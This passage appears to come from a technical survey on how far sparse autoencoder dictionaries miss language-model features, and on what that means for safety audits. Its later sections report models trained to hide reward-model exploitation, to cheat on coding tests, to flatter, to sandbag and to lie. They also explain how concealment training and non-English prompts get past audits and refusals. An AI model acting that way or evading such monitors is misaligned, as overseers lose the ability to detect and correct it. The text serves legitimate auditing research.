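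A random dictionary with no training covers 120 classes, more than the trained ReLU autoencoder. Most of the BatchTopK score could therefore come from having many sparse latents, whatever their directions. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may not be reliable.

The raw embedding is a poor tool for auditors despite its high coverage. When Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 groups, a typical raw number was related to 12 of them, so a person watching that number would learn little about which of the 12 was present. Unique coverage doesn't penalise this, so the raw embedding is useful as a baseline only for estimating how much information was available to the dictionary.

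Results for image models are less discouraging. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compared autoencoders with concepts learned from human labels. A random autoencoder did not recover meaningful versions of those concepts. The trained autoencoders' coverage increased with dictionary size but then levelled off, so adding latents may not close the remaining gap.

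### Supervised dictionaries

Superposition spreads a language model's features over many of an activation's numbers, so testing each number separately would be a poor baseline. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a better one by using labelled prompts to compute a dictionary for concepts chosen in advance. They then compared ordinary dictionaries with it.

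They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three facts describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which name comes first. For every possible value $v$ of these, such as "the name that appears once is Mary", the dictionary has the direction

$$\mathbf{u}_v = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_v - \bar{\mathbf{x}}$$

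where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_v$ is the average activation over prompts with that value and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over all prompts. The overall average plus three such directions approximates any activation in the task.

An average like this might only pick up a correlation, so Makelov and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Anna}}$. They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when they inserted the activations from a real prompt about Anna. The two answers agreed more than 80% of the time in every case. This was a demanding test, except possibly for edits to the repeated name, which often made little difference to the answer.

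Ordinary sparse autoencoders did worse. Those trained on prompts from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but needed several latents to do it. Those trained on general text often needed 32 or more latents and gave about as much control as task dictionaries with random directions. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

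The comparison also revealed a cause of missing features other than rarity. One part of the network represents both the name that appears once in a prompt and the name that is repeated, and the model's answer depends on each about equally. Every prompt contains both kinds of name, so they are equally common. But across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the autoencoders learned latents for many of the names that appear once and few of the repeated names. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers weakened the directions for the names that appear once, the number of latents for repeated names rose steadily. They call this effect feature occlusion and reproduced it in toy models.

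A feature can be common and affect the model's behaviour but still have no latent, because a slightly stronger feature usually occurs with it. For example, a model's judgement that a statement is false might be hard to find if a stronger representation of the statement's subject always accompanies it.

A useful dictionary might fail a test based on these three facts if it divides the task differently. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they also credited latents that represent combinations, such as a particular name in a particular position or a group of up to ten names.

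### The probe gap

A simpler baseline is a linear probe trained on the raw activations. The probe gap is the accuracy lost when a classifier has to use a few latents instead:

$$G_k = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{probe on } \mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{probe on } k \text{ latents})$$

If a probe detects a concept with 98% accuracy and the best single latent manages 90%, then $G_1$ is eight percentage points.

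Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, measured this gap for a concept that matters to safety: whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts from different sources. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (phrases meant to get round a model's refusals) and used different ones for testing. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained.

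The team expected a probe on raw activations to win on familiar data. They thought that a few good latents might do better on new data, because a probe with access to everything can learn accidental patterns. The results were the opposite of what they expected:

- The probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- The best single latent did worse. Further training of the dictionary on chat conversations helped considerably but didn't close the gap.
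- Five or more latents together nearly matched the raw probe on familiar data, but were less accurate on the new data.

Smith and colleagues describe this as consistent with work by Kantamneni and others from the same year, in which raw probes also beat latents on data unlike the training set. The latents did help in one way, by exposing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets, that a probe could have relied on instead of harmfulness. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the main comparison. They think they could have found them without a dictionary, and note that Kantamneni and others got similar results with simpler methods.

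Researchers disagreed about whether the gap reflects a flaw in the dictionaries. Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that a negative result counts more against that idea than against sparse autoencoders. A member of the team answered that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts.

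Another commenter pointed out that the test starts from a human concept, while a dictionary is supposed to find the model's own. If the model represents a concept that agrees with "harmful intent" in only 98% of cases, a dictionary with a perfect latent for that concept would still score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, because the model's version of the concept should predict that better.

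This objection shows that a probe gap doesn't prove a feature is missing. Smith and colleagues themselves allow that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent and that the probe may combine many others. But the gap does prove that the activations contain information the auditor can't get from any single latent, which is a problem for the audit whether or not a feature is missing. An auditor could recover most of that information by combining five latents, but finding the right five takes labelled examples, which the auditor could use to train the better probe instead. Probes are more dependable for detecting concepts on a list. A dictionary's main advantage would be finding concepts that aren't on the list, which this check doesn't measure.

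### Networks whose features are known

Coverage is easiest to interpret when researchers know every feature, as they do in artificial data, where they choose the features themselves. Board games come close, because the rules determine what there is to know about a position. In Othello, each of the 64 squares is empty or holds a black or white disc, which gives 192 properties that an experimenter can label without error. A network that plays the game may also represent properties missing from this list, such as which side is winning.

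A coverage figure from such a test doesn't carry over to a language model. Chanin and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that the same method can recover every feature or miss some occurrences of one, depending only on which features occur together. The occlusion result shows that the relative strength of features matters too. Applying the figure to a language model would require knowing how often the model's features occur, how strong they are and which occur together, and nobody knows this for undiscovered features.

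These tests are better at ruling methods out than at certifying them. An autoencoder that loses one of four known features under realistic conditions is unlikely to capture all of millions of unknown ones.

### A catalogue of safety latents

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to safety on a larger scale. They trained dictionaries on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and published a catalogue of 1,758 labelled latents covering pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

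To find them, they prepared 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other was a language model's rewrite that removed the concept and changed as little else as possible. For each latent, they computed how often it was active on the original query and inactive on the rewrite. They then kept the latents that were active on enough of the sensitive queries and few enough of the rewritten ones, and had a language model label them.

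The number of latents they found depended heavily on how many the dictionary allowed to be active at once. These figures are for five dictionaries trained on the same part of one layer, each with 20,480 latents:

| Active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

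The dictionary with by far the lowest reconstruction error had no safety latents that met the criteria. An auditor who chose the dictionary with the lowest error might have concluded that the model had no concept of violence.

The catalogue's count of latents doesn't measure coverage. Several entries have almost the same label, such as "adult content tags", so the 1,160 latents may represent far fewer concepts. Coverage is also a fraction of all the concepts, and there is no list of those. The count can show that one dictionary is more detailed than another, but not how much both miss.

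In one of the paper's case studies, Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 adult websites and tracked three latents that usually responded to such sites. For one well-known site, the model confidently gave the right answer while all three latents barely activated, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed the site. Weng and colleagues suggest that other latents may have carried the information, or that the model only weakly associates the site with adult content.

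Latent activation also depended on language. An English request about selling a child for sex activated latents for sexual exploitation, and the model refused. When the request was in Hindi, one of those latents did not activate, others activated more weakly, and the model gave a harmful answer. The paper attributes this to the model's poorer understanding of Hindi. A latent that passes the check in English may not work as a detector in other languages.

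The four areas also leave out much of what an audit for deception would need. Weng and colleagues name privacy leaks, models that copy themselves, and deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developers' aims) as subjects for future work. Sensitive queries about violence are easy to write, but it is much harder to write a pair of queries where the model deceives someone in response to one and is honest in response to the other.

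Some papers use "coverage" for the reverse measurement, which checks a dataset against a dictionary's latents. *Less is Enough* (2026) starts from a set of latents relevant to a task and counts each as covered if the data activate it above a fixed threshold. This helps a developer who wants more varied training data, and an auditor could use it to see which latents a set of test prompts never activates. But it can't detect features missing from the dictionary. Those features have no latents in the set, so a dataset can score 100% regardless of how many are missing.

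### Concepts that nobody listed

A list contains only the concepts its author thought of, and these are probably easier than average for a dictionary to capture. They tend to have names and to appear often in text, and common concepts are the most likely to have a latent. A dictionary may therefore cover a much larger share of the list than of all the concepts relevant to safety.

Suppose an auditor lists 200 concepts and finds latents for 190 of them, or 95%. If the model has another 1,000 safety-relevant features that the auditor didn't think of, and the dictionary has latents for 30% of those, its true coverage is 490 out of 1,200, or about 41%. The auditor couldn't detect the difference from this test. A longer list helps only if it adds the kinds of feature that the original list missed.

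An auditor can also list the right concept but test it with unsuitable examples. If the auditor tests "deception" with passages in which people lie, a latent can pass even if it doesn't respond to the model's own lies. Checking whether it does requires confirmed cases of the model lying, which auditors seldom have unless someone has deliberately induced the behaviour.

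## Estimating how many features have not been found

A check against a list of concepts can't show how many features are missing from both the dictionary and the list. An estimate of the model's total number of features would at least show how large this remainder is. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had no such estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet, and they wondered whether it was even right to think in terms of "all the features". The version of their paper that they posted in May 2026 still describes their set of features as incomplete.

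Since then, researchers have compared dictionaries with each other to see which features each one lacks. Statistical methods can use such comparisons to estimate how many features remain undiscovered, but they rely on assumptions that mostly don't hold for dictionaries.

### Comparing a dictionary with a larger one

A larger dictionary may contain features that a smaller one lacks, or it may only use several latents where the smaller one uses one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by "stitching", which means adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents the same thing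 twice, so the latent can only replace existing ones.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the study used cosine similarity to identify novel ones. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so the study counted these as novel. The threshold for Gemma 2 2B was 0.4.

They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, from 768 latents to 98,304, each twice the size of the one before. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the smallest dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's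 was 0.29 higher. The average over all 657 latents showed a similar difference, which is good evidence that the smallest dictionary was missing information and not just dividing it up more coarsely.

The error was still falling at the largest size. The first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by 6%. These reductions don't show how many features remain, because improving existing latents also reduces the error, and adding latents may not be able to remove some of it.

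The cosine rule can also misclassify a combination of known features as new. Suppose a latent in the larger dictionary combines three features equally, and the smaller dictionary has a separate latent for each. If the three directions are at right angles, the combined direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with each of them. The rule would classify the combined latent as novel, although the smaller dictionary already represents all three features.

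Stitching can only reveal features that the larger dictionary found. If both dictionaries lack a latent for the model's own deception, stitching won't reveal that it is missing.

### Why the count has no obvious end

Researchers conjectured in 2023 that a large enough dictionary would recover a fixed set of true features. One difficulty is that latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest Sonnet dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Training a larger autoencoder doesn't change the model, so the model presumably didn't gain ten new features for San Francisco.

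A single latent can also represent a combination of features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. For four attributes with ten values each, a dictionary needs 40 latents to represent the values separately, but 10,000 to represent every combination.

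To see how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, rather than on the model's activations. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them, on average, to describe each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given labels for a latent's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on the activations.

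The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these pieces may not fully account for many latents in the large dictionary. The experiments also used only two small models, and none of the dictionaries was close to the size of Sonnet's. Still, Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

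To estimate how many features are missing, an auditor needs a fixed unit for counting them, since "60% of the features" has no meaning if the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Other checks may not need one. If a dictionary detects every case of deception, it hardly matters whether it does so with one latent or eleven.

### Dictionaries trained from different starting points

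The list of features depends on the dictionary's size and also on the seed, a number that determines the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed. If training uncovered a fixed set of features, the two lists in each pair should have been nearly the same.

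They matched the latents in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder patterns. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. This rule is stricter than comparing decoder directions alone, which can match latents that are active on different inputs.

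Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Earlier work had found more than 90% agreement between GPT-2 dictionaries, but those were smaller and used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU dictionaries agree more than those with the newer TopK design.

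Some of the unshared latents look like real discoveries. One in the first Pythia dictionary was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, above the average of 0.72, but its partner in the second dictionary was an unrelated latent for characters inside longer words. The latents that were active least often tended to appear in only one dictionary. However, many unshared latents were active quite often, so rarity only partly explains why latents are unshared.

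The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same matching rule to compare dictionaries trained on up to 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
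| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality came close to the reference much earlier, often within 25 million tokens. An auditor who stopped training once reconstruction error levelled off could therefore get a feature list that would change substantially with more data.

These percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

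More data wouldn't necessarily make the lists converge. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two such dictionaries converge as the data grow, but only under several conditions, including that training gets close to the best possible dictionary and that only one set of directions is best. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many different solutions training can settle on.

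A less worrying possibility is that the dictionaries contain much the same information in different forms. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across runs. Suppose one dictionary covers a three-dimensional subspace with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another covers it with $\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1)$, $\tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$. The directions in each set are at right angles, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so none of them match under the matching rule, and the total is six features.

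This gives some reassurance about lost information, but less to someone who reads latents one at a time, because a direction that cleanly represents dishonesty in one run may be spread over three latents in the next.

### Estimating the total from two dictionaries

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population they can't fully observe, and one method they use is capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If 60% of the marked animals are in the second group, the second round probably caught about 60% of the whole population.

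Applied to dictionaries, each training run is a round of trapping. If two dictionaries contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ features, of which $m$ are shared, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two dictionaries each have 1,000 features and share 600. The estimated total is $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 / 600 \approx 1{,}667$. Together the dictionaries contain 1,400 different features, so about 267 are missing from both. The same calculation works for the two Pythia dictionaries if we treat every latent as a feature.

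| | Hypothetical pair | Pythia pair |
|---|---|---|
| Features in each dictionary | 1,000 | 32,768 |
| Shared | 600 | about 13,800 |
| Found in at least one | 1,400 | about 51,800 |
| Estimated total | 1,667 | about 78,000 |
| Estimated to be missing from both | 267 | about 26,200 |

Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Ghosh and colleagues make this calculation, and the 78,000 shouldn't be taken as a serious estimate. The method assumes that every feature is equally easy to find and that finding a feature in one run makes it no more likely to be found in another. If that were true, each of the Pythia model's features would have a 42% chance of appearing in any given run, and only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ of one dictionary's latents would be absent from eight others. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% were absent.

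The error has a predictable direction if features differ only in how easy they are to find. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a run finds feature $j$. Each dictionary then contains $\sum_j p_j$ features on average, and two independent runs share $\sum_j p_j^2$, so the estimate comes out near

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j p_j\right)^2}{\sum_j p_j^2} \;\le\; N$$

where $N$ is the true total. The two sides are equal only if every feature has the same probability.

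The shortfall can be large. Suppose a model has 500 features that every run finds and 10,000 that each run finds with 5% probability. Two dictionaries would have about 1,000 features each and share 525, which gives an estimated total of about 1,905, but the true total is 10,500. The auditor would believe that about 430 features were missing from both dictionaries, when about 9,000 were.

The matching rule affects the answer just as much. Between the BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million tokens and its reference, 28.9% of latents were shared under the strict rule, which implies a total of about 3.5 times the size of one dictionary. A looser rule, requiring only that the encoder and decoder agree on a partner, whatever the cosine, would raise the shared fraction to 83.5% and lower the total to 1.2 times that size. This rule is too loose, since in one case it matched a latent for the word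 "average" with one for mathematical formatting. But the 0.7 threshold is a convention, and two latents with a cosine of 0.69 may still represent the same feature.

### Predicting what the next dictionary would add

With many dictionaries, an auditor can ask an easier question: how many new features would one more run find? Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, studied this problem for genetics, where each person carries many genetic variants and researchers want to know whether sequencing another person is worth the cost. Their estimate is

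$$\hat{M}_n = \frac{K_{n,1}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, and $K_{n,1}$ is the number of features that appeared in exactly one of them. If 3,000 features each appear in exactly one of ten dictionaries, an eleventh dictionary should add about $3{,}000 / 10 = 300$ new features.

The formula comes from leaving out one run at a time. The features that only run 4 found, for example, are the ones it would have added if it had come last. Averaging the number of such features over all ten runs gives $K_{10,1}/10$. This estimates how many features the tenth run added to the first nine, so it tends to be slightly too high for the eleventh.

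In genetics, the number of new variants found in each additional person falls quickly as more people are studied. For part of the genome in people of European ancestry, the estimated number of new variants in the next person was about 56 after 20 people (95% confidence interval 39 to 89) and 22 after 40.

The share of latents found only once falls much more slowly for dictionaries. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, it was 58% with two dictionaries. With nine, about 35% of each dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. That makes about 103,000 latents found exactly once, so a tenth dictionary should add about 11,500 new ones.

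Paulo and Belrose also found that a curve with a constant term fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. If that constant persisted, every further run would add thousands of new latents, a pattern that no finite list of features could produce. Nine runs are too few to be confident about the long-run trend, but the pattern is what one would expect if many latents are arbitrary ways of dividing the same space. It also makes the estimated number of undiscovered latents a poor guide to the number of undiscovered features.

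### Where the assumptions fail

Ayed and colleagues assume that each feature appears in an observation independently of the others. A dictionary with a fixed number of latents violates this assumption, because a latent used for one feature is unavailable for another. The estimate is still valid, since leaving out one run at a time only requires that the runs be interchangeable. But the derivation of the confidence interval depends on independence, so the interval is no longer valid.

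A more serious problem is that every run has the same blind spots. Dictionaries trained on the same text will all do badly on subjects that the text lacks, and Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. The estimator predicts what another run of the same kind would find, so features that such runs can never find don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

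Features that are merely very hard to find cause almost as much trouble. Suppose a model has 100,000 features, and each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding any given one. After ten runs, about 99,000 would still be missing, but an eleventh run would find only about 99 of them. An auditor could predict that number correctly and still be badly wrong to conclude that the search was nearly finished.

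Ayed and colleagues propose using the estimate to decide when to stop collecting data, which is when the expected discoveries no longer justify the cost. This use is sensible here too, because a low estimate is a good reason not to train another dictionary of the same kind. However, it is weak evidence of completeness.

A better formula wouldn't solve this. In *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019), the same researchers prove that for any estimator, there is some set of probabilities for which the ratio of the estimate to the truth doesn't converge to one, however many observations there are. The ratio does converge to one for their own estimator when the probabilities fall off in a particular regular way, with a long tail of rare features. Nobody knows whether the chances of finding a model's features follow such a pattern.

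An auditor could vary the training text and the autoencoder's size and design between runs. This would reveal some features that similar runs all miss, but the runs would no longer be interchangeable, and the formula wouldn't predict what yet another kind of dictionary might find.

### Counting only the features that matter

Even an accurate total would not show which features are missing. The 267 features missing from both hypothetical dictionaries could all concern obscure place names, or one could be the variable that the model uses to track what it is hiding from the user. The auditor also cannot assume that safety-relevant features are as common among the missing as among the found. If 1% of the discovered features are relevant to safety, the same rate would put about three among the missing 267. But the missing features were the hardest to find, and features representing the model's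 own deception may well be among them.

One improvement is to apply the estimator only to the relevant latents. Suppose reviewers go through ten dictionaries and find 50 different features related to deception, 20 of which each appear in only one dictionary. An eleventh dictionary should add about two more, so the search is unfinished. This version also reduces the problem of splitting, because reviewers can merge latents that mean the same thing before they count. The estimate depends on reviewers labelling and flagging the latents correctly.

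If all 50 features appeared in at least two dictionaries, the estimate would be zero. But even if every assumption held, the 95% confidence interval that Ayed and colleagues derive would still allow for up to about seven new features in the next run. Ten dictionaries are a small sample, but training even that many for a large model would be very expensive. Auditors who want to know how often they miss a dangerous feature may learn more from models in which someone has deliberately planted one.

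## What audits of deceptive models show about missing features

Researchers can measure how often an audit works by training a model to hide an objective or habit, called a planted behaviour, and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. If the auditors fail, the researchers can work out why, because they know what to look for. They can check whether the dictionary had a latent for the behaviour, whether the latent fired, whether its label was right and whether anyone flagged it.

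### The first auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The flaws were invented. One, for example, was that reward models give high scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned about the flaws from synthetic documents, and further training taught it to exploit them and to conceal that it did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective.

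The dictionary's training text included the synthetic documents (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). This unusual advantage made it much more likely to have latents for the hidden subject than a dictionary trained on ordinary text.

Later experiments with automated auditors give some indication of how much the dictionary helped, which the teams' success doesn't show. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that played the same game using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Interpretability and the data search were both key to finding the objective. The rates may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic also used this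 game to develop the agent.

If interpretability helped the agent win, the dictionary probably contained a useful clue, and in many of the failed runs the agent did not recognize it. Anthropic reports that the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses.

An auditor could have found evidence of the flaws without the dictionary. With access to the training data, they could have found the documents by searching for text about reward models. Prompting could also have worked. When Marks and others had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed information about the flaws, compared with 1.2% when the model wrote the user's next message. At these rates, an auditor would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one hint in 20 third-person samples or in about 200 user messages.

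In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. After they trained the model not to confess, both prompting methods essentially stopped working. They then tried a public dictionary trained on the original Llama, without the synthetic documents. One of the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn fired on the synthetic documents and also when the model exploited a flaw, for example by writing needless decimals or recommending films.

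In the original Llama, this latent responds mainly to chemistry and technology, but also to text about machine learning. The dictionary had a latent that detected the behaviour, but a label based on the original model would have misled an auditor. The researchers already knew the secret when they examined the latent, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

### Dictionaries against simpler tools

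One planted objective is a small sample. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and cheating on programming tests. They taught each behaviour through either demonstrations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess by one of two methods. This gave 56 models. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

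| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied prompts for raw text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for user messages | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts with the answer's first words supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools have another language model write up to 100 different prompts, and none of them uses the audited model's internals. Dictionary latents helped little on any type of model. Taken together, the five tools that did use internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did nearly four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

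This is a fair test of one way to use a dictionary. The agent received a fixed list of the latents most active on 50 generic prompts. Another language model had already removed those that concerned syntax or seemed incoherent together. A latent that fires only when the model discusses Russia would probably not appear on such a list. The dictionary had also been trained on the original Llama, so it might have lacked a latent for anything new that the planting introduced. The low success rate could therefore reflect missing latents, unsuitable prompts or poor interpretation of the latents.

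One model was trained to express scepticism about AI regulation. Using only chat, the auditing agent identified this in one of 16 attempts. With the feature dictionary, it succeeded in eight, because latents for AI governance and regulation led it to ask about specific policies. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools, one that wrote raw text and one that supplied the first words of an answer.

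Another model cheated by hardcoding the expected answers to programming tests. The dictionary's latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems were active, but the agents didn't follow up on this clue and instead asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues note that agents have to pick the relevant latents from long lists without knowing what they are looking for.

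Prompting isn't always enough either. In another auditing game by Taylor and others, auditors with access only to inputs and outputs couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Silent latents labelled "deception"

Some researchers give a model a reason to lie rather than planting a behaviour in it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a board game in which one player secretly leads the Fascist team. They gave each model a made-up record of the game so far, told it that it was the leader, and had the other players demand to know its team. Admitting the truth would probably lose the model the game. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who call their findings preliminary.

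All 38 models lied at least once, but this is only weak evidence of how often they lie, because each model played between two and 30 games. A model that lied in only 10% of games would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 games.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception, but the model kept lying about its team. Adjusting latents about bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

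These results don't show that the dictionaries lack the relevant features, although the paper's subtitle describes current safety tools as blind to such lies. A latent for political falsehoods may respond to news reports about them. If so, it should not activate when a model lies about its team in a game. Gemma Scope also contained a possible sign of the lies, the latent for secrecy, but its label was not the expected one. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate.

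The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a latent is already inactive during a lie, turning it down changes little. A lie could also depend on several latents, or on the reconstruction error, in which case adjusting any single latent would not stop it.

A better test would have the model say the same sentence truthfully in some games and falsely in others. For example, it could say "I am a Liberal" both when it is on the Liberal team and when it is the Fascist leader. If some latent separates the two cases in new games, the dictionary has a detector, and the problem is in the labels or the search. If a probe on the raw activations separates them but no latent does, a missing latent becomes more likely, although this result alone doesn't prove it.

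The same paper reports more success with insider trading. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that tempted a compressed version of Llama 70B to trade on inside information, then compared latent activity when the model executed a trade and when it refused. Plots of the latents' combined activity showed separate clusters without using labels. However, the latents that differed most included ones for securities regulation, quantity fields and trade execution code. An answer that places an order would activate these even if the trade were legal. Because the experiment compared trading with refusing rather than lying with honesty, it doesn't show that unlabelled latents can detect deception.

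### Concealment compared with confession

A 2026 forum analysis came closer to the right comparison. It used the altered Llama from the replication and 3,573 pairs of answers, in which one answer to a prompt concealed the planted objective and the other confessed it. The analysis averaged the model's activations over each answer, ran the averages through a public dictionary with 65,536 latents, and tested whether each latent's activity differed between concealing and confessing answers.

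Testing so many latents produces false positives. At the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, about 3,300 of 65,536 unrelated latents would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

The $p$-value threshold keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The analysis reports that 43 latents passed, all more active during concealment. The count may be slightly off, because one latent listed as passing has a $p$-value about six times the threshold.

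A latent with a tiny $p$-value can still be a poor detector, because with thousands of examples even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The published code uses a test for unpaired groups. If activity followed a bell curve, a latent that just passed this test would have an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing, and the most significant latent listed would reach only about 0.58.

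The analysis also ran the same answers through the original Llama, which had no planted objective. If a latent shows the same difference in that model, it is responding to the wording of the answers rather than to anything added by planting the objective.

| Latent | Difference in altered model | Difference in original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
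| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Only latent 33404 appears to depend entirely on the added training. Latent 57634, which was not significant after the correction, differs more in the original model than in the altered one. Latent 6725 often fires on stock phrases about being an AI language model, and latent 53054 often fires on praise for the user's question. Both kinds of phrase are plausible ways to dodge a question, but an auditor searching for "deception" would not flag either latent.

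The comparison also requires thousands of confessions, and an auditor with even one wouldn't need the latents. The difference disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation instead of only the answer, so an auditor who averaged over too much text would have missed it.

### Choosing latents by their effect

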